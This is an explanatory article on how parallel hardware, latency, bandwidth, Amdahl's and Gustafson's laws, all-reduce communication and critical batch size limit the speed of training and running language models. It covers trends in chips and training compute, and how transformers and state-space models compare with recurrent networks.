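# Many Model Copies or One Fast Copy: Parallel Computing, Serial Speed, and the Limits Set by Latency and Bandwidth

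## Serial and parallel work, latency and bandwidth

Parallel computing means splitting a job among many processors that work at the same time. Companies train and run large language models this way, on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The chips in a cluster can work on many separate streams of text at once, which raises total output, or share the work of a single stream, which makes that stream faster. Doubling the number of chips usually about doubles total output, but it makes a single stream less than twice as fast, and past some point adding chips doesn't speed it up at all. The speedup depends on which parts of the computation have to wait for other parts, and on how long data takes to travel.

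### How a language model computes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. The average English token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, according to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, about a dozen in small models and more than a hundred in some large ones. Each layer multiplies the list by large matrices of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A part of each layer called attention also mixes in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a final formula converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

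A forward pass is one run through all the layers. In a model that uses all its weights for every token, it takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Such a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion FLOP per token.

Training adds two more stages. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which is how much the prediction error would change with a slight change in each weight. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, count two matrix multiplications in the backward pass for each one in the forward pass, so the two passes together take about six FLOP per weight and token. An optimisation algorithm then updates the weights, shifting them all slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and this completes one training step.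 According to Avesani and colleagues, each update usually uses 1 million to 10 million tokens of text. The next step needs the new weights, so it cannot start until the update is finished.

To generate text, the software picks a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes roughly 1,000 forward passes, one after another. When training on an existing text of 1,000 tokens, a single forward pass can make the predictions for all the positions together, because every token is known in advance.

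### Chips and the links between them

A GPU combines many arithmetic units with several kinds of memory. Nvidia's H100 has 132 compute cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, and its newer B200 has 148, according to *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of the online book *How to Scale Your Model*. A small, fast memory on the processor die holds the pieces of a matrix that the cores are working on. The main memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is outside the die and holds far more, but takes longer to read.

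*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) takes one GPU's on-chip cache to be 50 megabytes, while a single layer of Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, occupies about 1.75 gigabytes. A single GPU therefore has to stream the weights in from main memory on every pass. If they arrive too slowly, its arithmetic units sit idle, which lowers utilisation, the share of the chip's peak arithmetic that does useful work.

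A measurement by Avesani and colleagues shows how much utilisation can vary on one chip. They trained a model of about 128 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on an Nvidia L40S. The chip processed about 65,000 tokens a second when given one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time, and about 105,000 when given 32 sequences at a time. At six FLOP per weight per token, useful arithmetic rose from about 50 trillion to about 81 trillion operations a second. The chip's peak stayed the same, so utilisation rose by about 60%.

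Chips also exchange data with each other. Inside a server, they use either PCI Express, a general-purpose connection that carries up to about 128 gigabytes a second in version 6.0, or a dedicated link such as Nvidia's NVLink. Data sent between servers crosses a network such as InfiniBand, which generally has longer delays and less capacity per chip.

Two numbers describe any of these links. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, however small the message. Bandwidth is the amount of data that can move per second once it is flowing. To a first approximation,

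time = latency + message size / bandwidth.

On a link with a latency of 1 microsecond, Erdil's round figure for one hop between neighbouring GPUs, and a bandwidth of 128 gigabytes a second, a message of 1,000 bytes has 1 microsecond of latency and takes 0.008 microseconds to transmit. A message of 256 megabytes, the size of the GPT-2-sized model's gradient at two bytes per weight, also has 1 microsecond of latency but takes 2,000 microseconds to transmit. Doubling the bandwidth would almost halve the total time for the large message and barely change it for the small one. Latency and transmission time are equal for a message of 128,000 bytes.

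Real links perform somewhat worse than this because they also carry control data, which Avesani and colleagues estimate adds 5 to 10% on PCI Express. The distinction between latency and bandwidth still matters because bandwidth is easier to improve. Adding a second cable doubles the bandwidth but leaves the latency unchanged. Latency and bandwidth also determine how long a chip takes to read from its own memory.

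### Copies, replicas, serial speed and throughput

"Running more copies of a model" can mean adding streams of work or adding sets of weights. Here, a copy is one independent stream of work, such as one conversation or one agent working on one programming task. A replica is one full set of the model's weights, held by one chip or by several together. Many copies can share a replica because the chip can read a weight from main memory once and apply it to all of them.

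Serial speed is the number of tokens one copy generates per second, and throughput is the total across all copies. A replica that serves 100 copies at 50 tokens a second each has a throughput of 5,000 tokens a second. Adding a second replica with 100 more copies doubles throughput to 10,000, but serial speed stays at 50. A 3,000-token answer therefore takes a minute with either one replica or two.

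A replica does not always fit on one chip. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, more than many GPUs can hold. Avesani and colleagues estimate that training needs four to ten times as much memory as the weights alone. Engineers can spread one replica over several chips by giving each chip different layers (pipeline parallelism) or by splitting the matrices inside each layer (tensor parallelism). In data parallelism, several replicas process different training examples and combine their gradients.

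### Work, span and the limits on speedup

Computer scientists describe a parallel job by its work, the total number of operations, and its span, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each has to wait for the one before. If the scheduler never leaves any of the p processors idle while an operation is ready to run, the job's running time is at least the larger of work/p and span, and at most about work/p + span. Princeton University's *parallel schedules* states both bounds.

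Consider a job of 1,000 one-second operations whose longest chain is 50 operations. One processor needs 1,000 seconds, and ten need between 100 and 150. A thousand processors need 50 or 51 seconds, and a million still need 50, because the operations in the chain must run one after another. The greatest possible speedup is the work (1,000 seconds) divided by the span (50 seconds), or 20.

The layers of a language model form a serial chain because each takes the output of the one below as its input. Generation adds a second chain across tokens, so a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens has to complete 100,000 layer computations in sequence. In training, the same 1,000 tokens go through the layers together, and the forward and backward passes take about 200 sequential stages in total. The long chain in training is the series of training steps, since each step can't start until the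 previous update is finished.

Adding chips shortens a single forward pass only if the work is divided in the right way. Avesani and colleagues consider a forward pass of 12 layers at 20 milliseconds each, or 240 milliseconds in total. If eight GPUs each take different layers, one group of examples still needs 240 milliseconds, plus the time for transfers between chips, although several groups can be in progress at once. If the eight GPUs instead split every layer among them, the assumed time falls to about 3 milliseconds per layer, or 36 in total. This is possible because a layer consists of many multiplications that can run side by side, so only part of its 20 milliseconds is span. However, the GPUs must then exchange partial results about every 1.5 milliseconds.

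The best-known statement of the limit goes back to Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, who was defending fast single processors against proposals to connect many slower ones. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs were "data management housekeeping", which seemed to be sequential. A dedicated system might halve that share but hardly cut it to a third. Overhead alone would then hold the gain to five to seven times the sequential rate. His paper contains no equation. Amdahl's law is the formula that others later drew from it:

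speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N),

where N is the number of processors and p now stands for the fraction of the original running time that can be divided among them. If 95% of a job is parallel, 1,000 processors give 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), a speedup of about 19.6. However many processors there are, the serial 5% takes as long as before, and the speedup never exceeds 20.

Two decades later, in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson answered with results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. Three physics and engineering programs with serial fractions of 0.4 to 0.8% had reached speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. For those fractions, Amdahl's formula limits the speedup to about 110 to 200. Gustafson explained that people who get a bigger machine seldom run the old problem on it. They refine the grid or simulate more time steps until the job again takes as long as they are willing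 to wait, so that "run time, not problem size, is constant". The parallel part grows with the machine, while the serial part hardly grows. If the serial part takes a fraction s of the run time on N processors, one processor would take s + (1 − s)N times as long to do the same enlarged job, and that ratio is the scaled speedup.

| Processors | Amdahl: same job, 5% of the original time is serial | Gustafson: enlarged job, 5% of the parallel run is serial |
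|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.55 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 19.96 | 9,500 |

The two columns are consistent. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argues that the laws are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding them, and the arithmetic supports this. A serial part that takes 5% of the run time on 1,000 processors would take only about 0.005% on one processor, because the parallel part takes so much longer there. With a serial share of 0.005%, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 950.

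Gustafson's reply helps anyone who can use a larger job, such as a finer simulation or more conversations served at once, but not someone who needs one fixed job finished sooner. The fixed job is still subject to Amdahl's limit, and in practice its speedup falls somewhat short of that limit, because neither Amdahl's formula nor Gustafson's counts the time that processors spend exchanging data or interfering with each other. Amdahl himself roughly allowed for this when he estimated that two processors sharing a memory would take about 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver about 1.8 times the performance.

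### How chips combine their results: the all-reduce

The exchange that comes up most often below is the all-reduce. Each chip in a group starts with its own list of numbers, the chips add the lists entry by entry, and every chip ends up with the summed list. Data parallelism needs one all-reduce per weight update to combine the gradients from different examples. Tensor parallelism needs several in every layer because each chip has computed only part of a sum.

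The simplest method is for every chip to send its whole list to every other chip. Arranging the chips in a ring reduces the data sent. Suppose four chips each hold four numbers, and each chip sends only to the next one, with chip 4 sending to chip 1. In the first round, chip 1 sends its first number, chip 2 its second, chip 3 its third and chip 4 its fourth, and each receiver adds the number it receives to its own number in that position. In each of the next two rounds, every chip passes on the sum it has just formed, and the receiver adds again. After three rounds, every chip holds one finished total. The chips then pass the finished totals around the ring in three more rounds, with each receiver overwriting its old number instead of adding.

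| After round | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 | Chip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4004 | 11, 20, 30, 40 | 100, 220, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, 3300, 4000 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3303, 4004 | 11, 20, 30, 4044 | 111, 220, 300, 400 | 1000, 2220, 3300, 4000 |
| 3 | 1, **2222**, 3303, 4004 | 11, 20, **3333**, 4044 | 111, 220, 300, **4444** | **1111**, 2220, 3300, 4000 |
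| 6 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 |

In a real training run, each "number" is a quarter of the gradient, tens of millions of values or more. Each chip sends six of these quarters, or one and a half times the size of the gradient, compared with three times its size under the crude method. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph prove that no scheme in which chips pass along partial sums can move less data in total than the ring, though network switches that do some of the adding can roughly halve the load on the GPUs.

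For N chips the ring takes 2(N − 1) rounds. The usual estimate of its duration, which appears in *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025), has one term for latency and one for bandwidth:

time = 2(N − 1) × latency + 2 × ((N − 1)/N) × message size / bandwidth.

On the link from the earlier example, four chips combining a 256-megabyte gradient spend 6 microseconds on latency and 3,000 on transmission. With 1,000 chips, latency grows to about 2,000 microseconds, while transmission grows only to about 4,000 because each chip still sends no more than twice the gradient's size. For a small message, nearly all the time is latency. The list of numbers that represents one token inside the GPT-2-sized model is about 1,500 bytes, and the latency of its all-reduce is 6 microseconds on four chips and 2,000 on a thousand.

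Chips can trade bandwidth for lower latency by passing their sums up and down a branching tree instead of around a ring. For 1,000 chips, this takes about 20 rounds instead of 1,998, but the links near the top of the tree can become a bottleneck for large messages. Avesani and colleagues therefore recommend trees for small messages and rings for large ones.

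## Why machine-learning progress has relied on parallel computing

Amdahl's case for the fast single processor remained sound for more than thirty years. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, ran at up to 740 kilohertz. By 2005, a desktop processor ran at about 3.4 gigahertz, some 4,600 times as many clock cycles a second. A processor completes one small stage of its work in each cycle, so a faster clock speeds up even programs whose operations must run one after another.

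Clock speeds stopped rising quickly around the beginning of 2003, according to a 2005 article by Herb Sutter in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. He noted that workstations would have been running at 10 gigahertz if the earlier trend had continued, but Intel had just abandoned its plans for a 4-gigahertz chip. The fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts, less than twice the speed of twenty years ago.

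### Why clocks stopped getting faster

Sutter blamed heat, power consumption and leaking current. The power that a chip uses for switching its transistors is roughly proportional to

number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency,

where capacitance is the charge that a transistor needs per volt. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's length and width by a factor of 1.4. Twice as many transistors fit on the chip, capacitance and voltage each fall by a factor of 1.4, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. The product is 2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 1. Each generation of chips could therefore have twice the transistors and a 40% faster clock without running any hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

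Dennard scaling ended because voltage couldn't keep falling. At low voltages a transistor doesn't switch off completely, so current leaks through it. If the voltage stays constant, the same shrinkage doubles the chip's power. Voltage had been falling more slowly than Dennard's rule required since the 1990s, while designers raised clock speeds faster than the rule allowed. Power per unit of chip area rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005. Dennard scaling weakened markedly around 2007 and had almost disappeared by 2012.

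The number of transistors per chip continued to grow, and manufacturers used the extra ones to build more processing cores because this could increase performance without using more power. A slower clock also allows a lower voltage, and by the power formula, cutting both by 20% cuts power roughly in half (0.8³ is 0.51). Two cores at 80% speed then use about as much power as one core at full speed and do up to 1.6 times the work, if the work can be divided between them. GPUs take this much further, with thousands of simple arithmetic units running at less than 2 gigahertz.

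### Where the growth in training compute came from

Machine learning suits such chips because most of its arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which consists of many independent sums. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the computation used to train AI models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010. For the largest models since 2018, it splits the growth into three factors. The last column of the table below compounds each yearly rate over six years.

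| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth (logarithmic) | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | about 40% | 23× |
| Peak arithmetic per chip | 1.41× | about 27% | 8× |
| Length of the training run | 1.53× | about 33% | 13× |

The three yearly rates multiply to about 3.6, below the 4.2 that Epoch measures directly, because many models lack a figure for at least one factor. Better utilisation may also have added a little. Epoch found utilisation growing about 1.1 times a year, but left it out because only 22 models had usable estimates.

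Using more chips adds parallel work, and a longer run adds more steps at the same speed. Increases in arithmetic per chip have come mostly from doing more operations in each clock cycle, rather than from a faster clock. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares the leading machine of early 2019, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit, with that of March 2025, xAI's Colossus. Summit had 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips, while Colossus had 200,000 H100s and H200s and more than 50 times the peak performance. Since Colossus had only about seven times as many chips, each chip must have done seven or eight times as much arithmetic per second. A V100 runs at about 1.5 gigahertz and an H100 at just under 2, so the faster clock accounts for a factor of 1.3 at most.

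Pilz and colleagues find that among the ten leading machines at any given time between 2019 and 2025, the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Total performance therefore grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, compared with 1.45 for the top conventional supercomputer between 1994 and 2023. The researchers attribute the difference to faster-growing investment and to chips designed for parallel matrix operations. The performance of companies' machines alone, measured in the fastest number format each chip supports, grew by a factor of about 3.0 a year. Training runs also became 1.4 times longer each year, and the two factors multiply to 4.2, which matches the growth in training compute.

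The survey covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity. The largest company clusters in it could consistently do about ten times as much arithmetic per second as the largest known training runs needed. Training runs also grew. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* reports 800 GPUs for a Google model in 2016 and 16,384 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, an average increase of about 46% a year.

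More recent figures show the largest sites growing faster still. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. The record rose from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at Colossus in September 2024 to about 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in late May 2026. These figures measure total arithmetic capacity, so the growth reflects both more chips and better ones. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown by only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

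### How long a training run is worth

Developers can get more computation out of the same chips by running them for longer. In a sample of 38 frontier language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It expects that extending training runs beyond about nine months will not be worthwhile.

The reasoning goes back to Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*. Suppose that a developer has to finish a model by a fixed date, while hardware and algorithms improve at a continuous rate g per year. A run of L years must start L years before the deadline, using the technology of that time. Its effective computation is proportional to

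L × e^(−gL).

The first factor grows with the length of the run, and the second shrinks because a longer run uses older technology. Their product is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch assumes that each year algorithms improve 3-fold and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. Then g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If the current trend continues, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

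A run can last somewhat longer than nine months with little loss. By the same formula, a 12-month run gets only about 6% less effective computation than a run of the best length, but an 18-month run gets 30% less and a two-year run gets less than half as much. The best length also depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. It is about 12 months if algorithms improve only 2-fold a year, and less than 6 months if they improve 6-fold. With hardware progress alone, *The Longest Training Run* put the limit at 3.55 years.

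That earlier analysis also accounted for growing budgets, which give developers another reason to wait. It put the limit on run length at less than 3 months for developers who cannot upgrade their hardware during a run, and less than 1.2 years for those who can. Epoch now gives budgets less weight, because developers can add newly bought chips during a run.

If run length stops growing and the other trends continue, total training compute will grow more slowly. To maintain the old rate, developers would have to multiply the number of chips by about 2.6 each year instead of 1.69. The economic limit on long runs therefore makes progress depend even more on parallel hardware, and on whether one training run can use it (see "How large a training run communication allows").

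### Recurrent networks and transformers

Extra chips help only if the model's computation can be divided among them. Until about 2017, most neural networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network goes through the text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, the hidden state, which is a list of numbers. At each token it computes

new state = tanh(A × old state + B × token),

where A and B are matrices of weights and tanh squeezes every number into the range between −1 and 1. The state at token 4,000 depends on the state at token 3,999, and so on back to the start. Having the whole text in advance, as in training, doesn't remove this chain.

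The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, has no running state. Attention needs only the output of the layer below, so a layer can process all positions in a training text at once. The table counts the serial stages for a 4,000-token training text, where one stage is one layer's computation at one position or at many in parallel.

| | 1 layer, forward | 100 layers, forward | 100 layers, forward and backward |
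|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 4,000 | 4,099 | 8,198 |
| Transformer | 1 | 100 | 200 |

The recurrent network needs 4,099 stages for 100 layers, rather than 400,000, because its layers can work at the same time. The second layer can process the first token while the first layer processes the second token. Classic recurrent networks had only a few layers, which makes the relative difference from a transformer larger. With four layers, the forward pass takes 4,003 stages in the recurrent network and 4 in the transformer.

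The transformer achieves its short span by doing more work. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, which for 4,000 tokens means about 8 million pairs in every layer, while a recurrent layer updates its state only 4,000 times. The extra work is usually worthwhile on a chip with thousands of arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle, though it often wouldn't be on a single slow processor.

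Developers could use parallel chips to some extent with recurrent networks by training on many separate texts at once. But each weight update still had to wait for the whole chain of sequential steps, and larger batches eventually stop reducing the number of updates needed (see "How many replicas can usefully train one model").

### The hardware lottery

Transformers may have succeeded because they are better models of language, or because they suit GPUs. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is superior to the alternatives.

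Hooker's main example is deep learning. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the method for computing gradients, by the 1960s and had trained convolutional networks with it by 1989, but the field took about two more decades to accept deep networks as promising. Ordinary processors handled matrix multiplication badly because all the data had to pass through a narrow channel to memory. GPUs, built for video games, happened to multiply matrices well. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

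This is good evidence that unsuitable hardware can delay a good idea, although large labelled datasets also arrived in those years. It is weaker evidence that hardware leads researchers to adopt inferior ideas, because showing that would require knowing how the alternatives would have done on chips designed for them. Hooker concedes that this is hard to establish. Her closest case is capsule networks, a 2017 image-recognition design that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. Nobody knows whether they would have been worth using on better-suited chips.

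*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the argument to transformers. Chips tuned for them could lock in the design and leave alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines many tokens at once, without efficient hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more optimistic, pointing out that researchers can also influence the hardware, because algorithms that need a new kind of chip help create a market for it. That influence is probably slow. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and manufacturers mostly optimise for models that already have customers.

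Newer recurrent models offer a partial test. In many of them, including the state-space models, the tanh is gone and the state follows a linear rule:

new state = a × old state + b,

where a and b may depend on the current token but not on the state. Two such steps in a row combine into one step of the same form, with a₂a₁ in place of a, and a₂b₁ + b₂ in place of b. A chip can therefore combine neighbouring tokens in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For 4,000 tokens, this takes about 12 rounds, and about 12 more to fill in the states in between, instead of 4,000 steps. The tanh had prevented this shortcut, because two tanh steps don't reduce to one.

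Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, a state-space model, in 2023. It trains in this way and performed about as well as transformers at the sizes they tested, up to about 3 billion weights. Its successor, Mamba-2, restricts the rule further so that most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do fastest. Companies including AI21 and Nvidia have since released models that mix state-space layers with attention.

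These models are evidence against the strongest reading of the hardware lottery, since recurrence came back without any special chip. But researchers first had to rewrite it to suit GPUs, which supports Hooker's more general claim that hardware influences which ideas succeed. The old, nonlinear kind of recurrence has not been tested comparably at large scale. It may have been useful, because a model with a fixed number of parallel layers cannot carry out some computations that need a long chain of serial steps (see "Which problems need serial steps").

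### Parallel reading and serial writing

Transformers and linear recurrent models can process tokens in parallel only when the text already exists, as it does in training on existing documents and when a model reads a user's prompt. Both must write new text one token at a time, even though a linear recurrent model's state stays the same size as the text gets longer. A 100-layer transformer needs 100 serial stages to read a 4,000-token prompt, but about 400,000 to write an answer of the same length.

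Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, brings serial generation into training as well. An early example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, which Epoch AI notes used most of its training compute to simulate games. A language model trained this way has to write an attempt before anyone can score it. Developers can run thousands of attempts in parallel, but the longest one still takes just as long.

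## How many replicas can usefully train one model

Developers who add chips to a training run usually use them for more replicas, trained with data parallelism. All replicas begin a training step with identical weights, and each computes a gradient from different examples in the batch. An all-reduce then sums the gradients. Every replica divides the sum by the number of replicas and makes the same update, so their weights stay identical.

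A single replica working through the whole batch would compute the same update, apart from rounding. With a batch of 4 million tokens, 500 replicas process 8,000 tokens each, and 1,000 replicas process 4,000 each. Developers can't split a fixed batch indefinitely, because a replica with few tokens uses its chips poorly and the all-reduce still takes just as long. Once each replica's share is too small, adding replicas requires a larger batch. The number of replicas that can usefully train together therefore depends mainly on how large a batch is worth using, at least when they combine their gradients at every step (for the alternative, see "Training replicas that communicate rarely").

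### Why larger batches help less and less

A batch gives only an estimate of the true gradient, the average over all the text the model might see. Different examples push the weights in different directions, and averaging over B examples divides the variance of the estimate by B. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, calculated how much faster a model learns as this noise shrinks. They approximated the loss, which measures prediction error, by a quadratic function near the current weights. If an update moves the weights by ε times the estimated gradient, the expected change in loss is

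−ε|G|² + ½ε² × (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

Here G is the true gradient, H describes the curvature of the loss, and Σ describes how much the gradient varies between examples. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. A larger batch reduces the noise and so allows a longer step. With the best choice of ε,

improvement per step = maximum improvement / (1 + noise scale / B).

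The gradient noise scale is tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG. If the curvature is the same in every direction, the scale simplifies to the total variance of the per-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient.

If a model has a single weight with a true gradient of 1, and the gradients for individual examples vary around that value with a standard deviation of 10, the noise scale is 10²/1², or 100 examples.

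| Batch size | Typical error in the gradient | Improvement per step, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 99% |

Increasing the batch from 1 example to 10 takes ten times the computation and gives about nine times the progress per step. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 again takes ten times the computation, but adds less than a tenth to the progress, because the gradient is nearly exact by then and most of the extra replicas duplicate the others' computation.

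### The trade-off between steps and computation

McCandlish and colleagues extended this result from one step to a whole training run. If a run reaches a given loss in S steps and uses E examples, then

(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1,

where Smin is the smallest number of steps that could reach that loss, with unlimited batches, and Emin is the smallest number of examples, with very small batches. They define the critical batch size, Bcrit, as Emin/Smin. Since E is B times S, the formula is equivalent to

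S = Smin × (1 + Bcrit/B) and E = Emin × (1 + B/Bcrit).

| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples and computation, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 × critical | 2 | 2 |
| 10 × critical | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 × critical | 1.01 | 101 |

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum computation. Making the batch ten times larger reduces steps only from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum, while computation rises from 2 to 11 times the minimum.

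Suppose a model needs at least 1 trillion tokens and has a critical batch size of 4 million tokens, so Smin is 250,000 steps. Each replica processes 8,000 tokens per step, and each step takes 2 seconds, including the all-reduce. With 500 replicas, the run takes 500,000 steps, or 11.6 days. With 5,000 replicas, it takes 6.4 days. With a million, it would still take 5.8 days, even if the all-reduce took no longer with that many replicas. To finish sooner, the developer has to make each step faster or find an optimisation algorithm that needs fewer steps.

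The number of steps can also be written as Smin + Emin/B, which has the same form as Amdahl's law, with Smin as the serial part. Unlike the surplus processors in Amdahl's law, which sit idle, surplus replicas keep processing nearly redundant examples and draw full power.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on image recognition, image generation, language modelling and games. They trained models at many batch sizes and tuned the learning rate (which sets the length of each update) separately for each. The formula fitted most of the results well. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images, for a small network that learned to reproduce its input, to at least 10 million observations, for a system that played the video game Dota 2. The Dota lower bound comes from the batch size its developers used, because a full set of runs would have cost too much. The noise scale generally predicted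 the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten.

The critical batch size also typically grew tenfold or more during a run. As the loss falls, the true gradient gets smaller while the variation between examples stays about the same, so averaging out the noise takes more examples.

### Does the limit depend on loss, model size or data?

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted a scaling law for transformers in which the critical batch size depends only on the loss. The critical batch size doubled each time the loss fell by about 13%, and reached 1 to 2 million tokens for the largest models they could train. If this law is right, a larger model can use more replicas because it reaches a lower loss.

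Larger models usually train on more data, so either could explain the growth. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* They trained transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights on web text and counted the steps each needed to reach a target loss at different batch sizes. They define the critical batch size as the largest at which a run needs at most 20% more steps than it would under perfect scaling from a small batch. On McCandlish's curve, a 20% overhead occurs at about a fifth of his critical batch size, so the two definitions can give figures that differ fivefold for the same model.

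When Zhang and colleagues increased the data in proportion to model size, the critical batch size grew as the number of weights to the power 0.47. The fitted formula gives about 0.4 million tokens for the smallest model and 1.3 million for the largest. When they held the data at about 3 billion tokens, the exponent fell to 0.087. Doubling both the model and the data therefore raises the critical batch size by 39%, while doubling the model alone raises it by 6%. They then trained a 302-million-weight model on 0.28 to 4 times the standard amount of data, and the critical batch size grew with the data much as it had when model and data grew together.

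These results are hard to reconcile with Kaplan's law, because the larger models reached lower losses on the same data and so should have had clearly larger critical batch sizes. Instead, the critical batch size hardly changed with model size. Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. As a suitably initialised network gets wider, its training curve approaches a limit that no longer depends on width, so the critical batch size must level off too. Their argument that critical batch size grows with data is less direct, because they proved it for linear regression and not for transformers.

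In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Cerebras checked the relationship with a different training method. They trained hundreds of models similar to GPT-2 on 20 to 1,280 tokens per weight. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against data and used it to find how much data a target loss required. They then applied McCandlish's formula to get the critical batch size, which grew roughly as the square root of the data, with a fitted exponent of about 0.49 to 0.53. Critical batch sizes for models of different sizes lay close to a single line when plotted against data, but not when plotted against loss.

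The two teams used different text, learning-rate schedules and definitions, so their close agreement is good evidence for a square-root law at these scales. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also fits a law in which model size hardly affects the relation between batch size and the number of steps needed to reach a target loss, but data does affect it.

If the critical batch size grows as the square root of the data, the minimum number of steps does too. A run with 100 times as much data can use about ten times as many replicas, but also needs about ten times as many steps. The table uses Zhang's fit for the 302-million-weight model, given by Bergsma and colleagues as 22.91 × D^0.47 for D tokens of data. Its step counts include the 20% overhead.

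| Training data (tokens) | Critical batch size (tokens) | Training steps | Replicas, at 8,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.1 million | 10,000 | 140 |
| 100 billion | 3.4 million | 35,000 | 420 |
| 1 trillion | 10 million | 120,000 | 1,250 |
| 10 trillion | 30 million | 410,000 | 3,700 |

Zhang's runs used at most about 25 billion tokens, so the last row is a 400-fold extrapolation. A larger model also takes longer per step, which matters for the largest runs (see "How large a training run communication allows").

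A developer who wants to finish training sooner can train a smaller model on more data. The smaller model's steps are quicker, and its larger dataset supports more replicas. Bergsma and colleagues found that, with large batches, models with 266 million weights and 80 tokens per weight beat models with 610 million weights and 20 tokens per weight on both time and computation. The time comparison assumes that step time is proportional to model size. If engineers could spread each step over so many chips that a large model's step took no longer than a small one's, only the number of steps would matter, and a large model trained on less data would finish first. Transformers can't reach that extreme, because their layers have to run in sequence.

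### How the limit changes during a run

A single critical batch size for a whole run is an average over its early and late stages. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it at separate points in the training of OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, two models from the Allen Institute for AI with public weights and data. From each saved version of a model, they started several short runs with different batch sizes, multiplying the learning rate by √k when they multiplied the batch size by k. They compared the losses after 2 billion tokens and defined the critical batch size as the largest batch size whose loss was within 0.01 of the loss from smaller batches.

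The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The curves for the two models looked similar, which again suggests that model size has little effect on the critical batch size.

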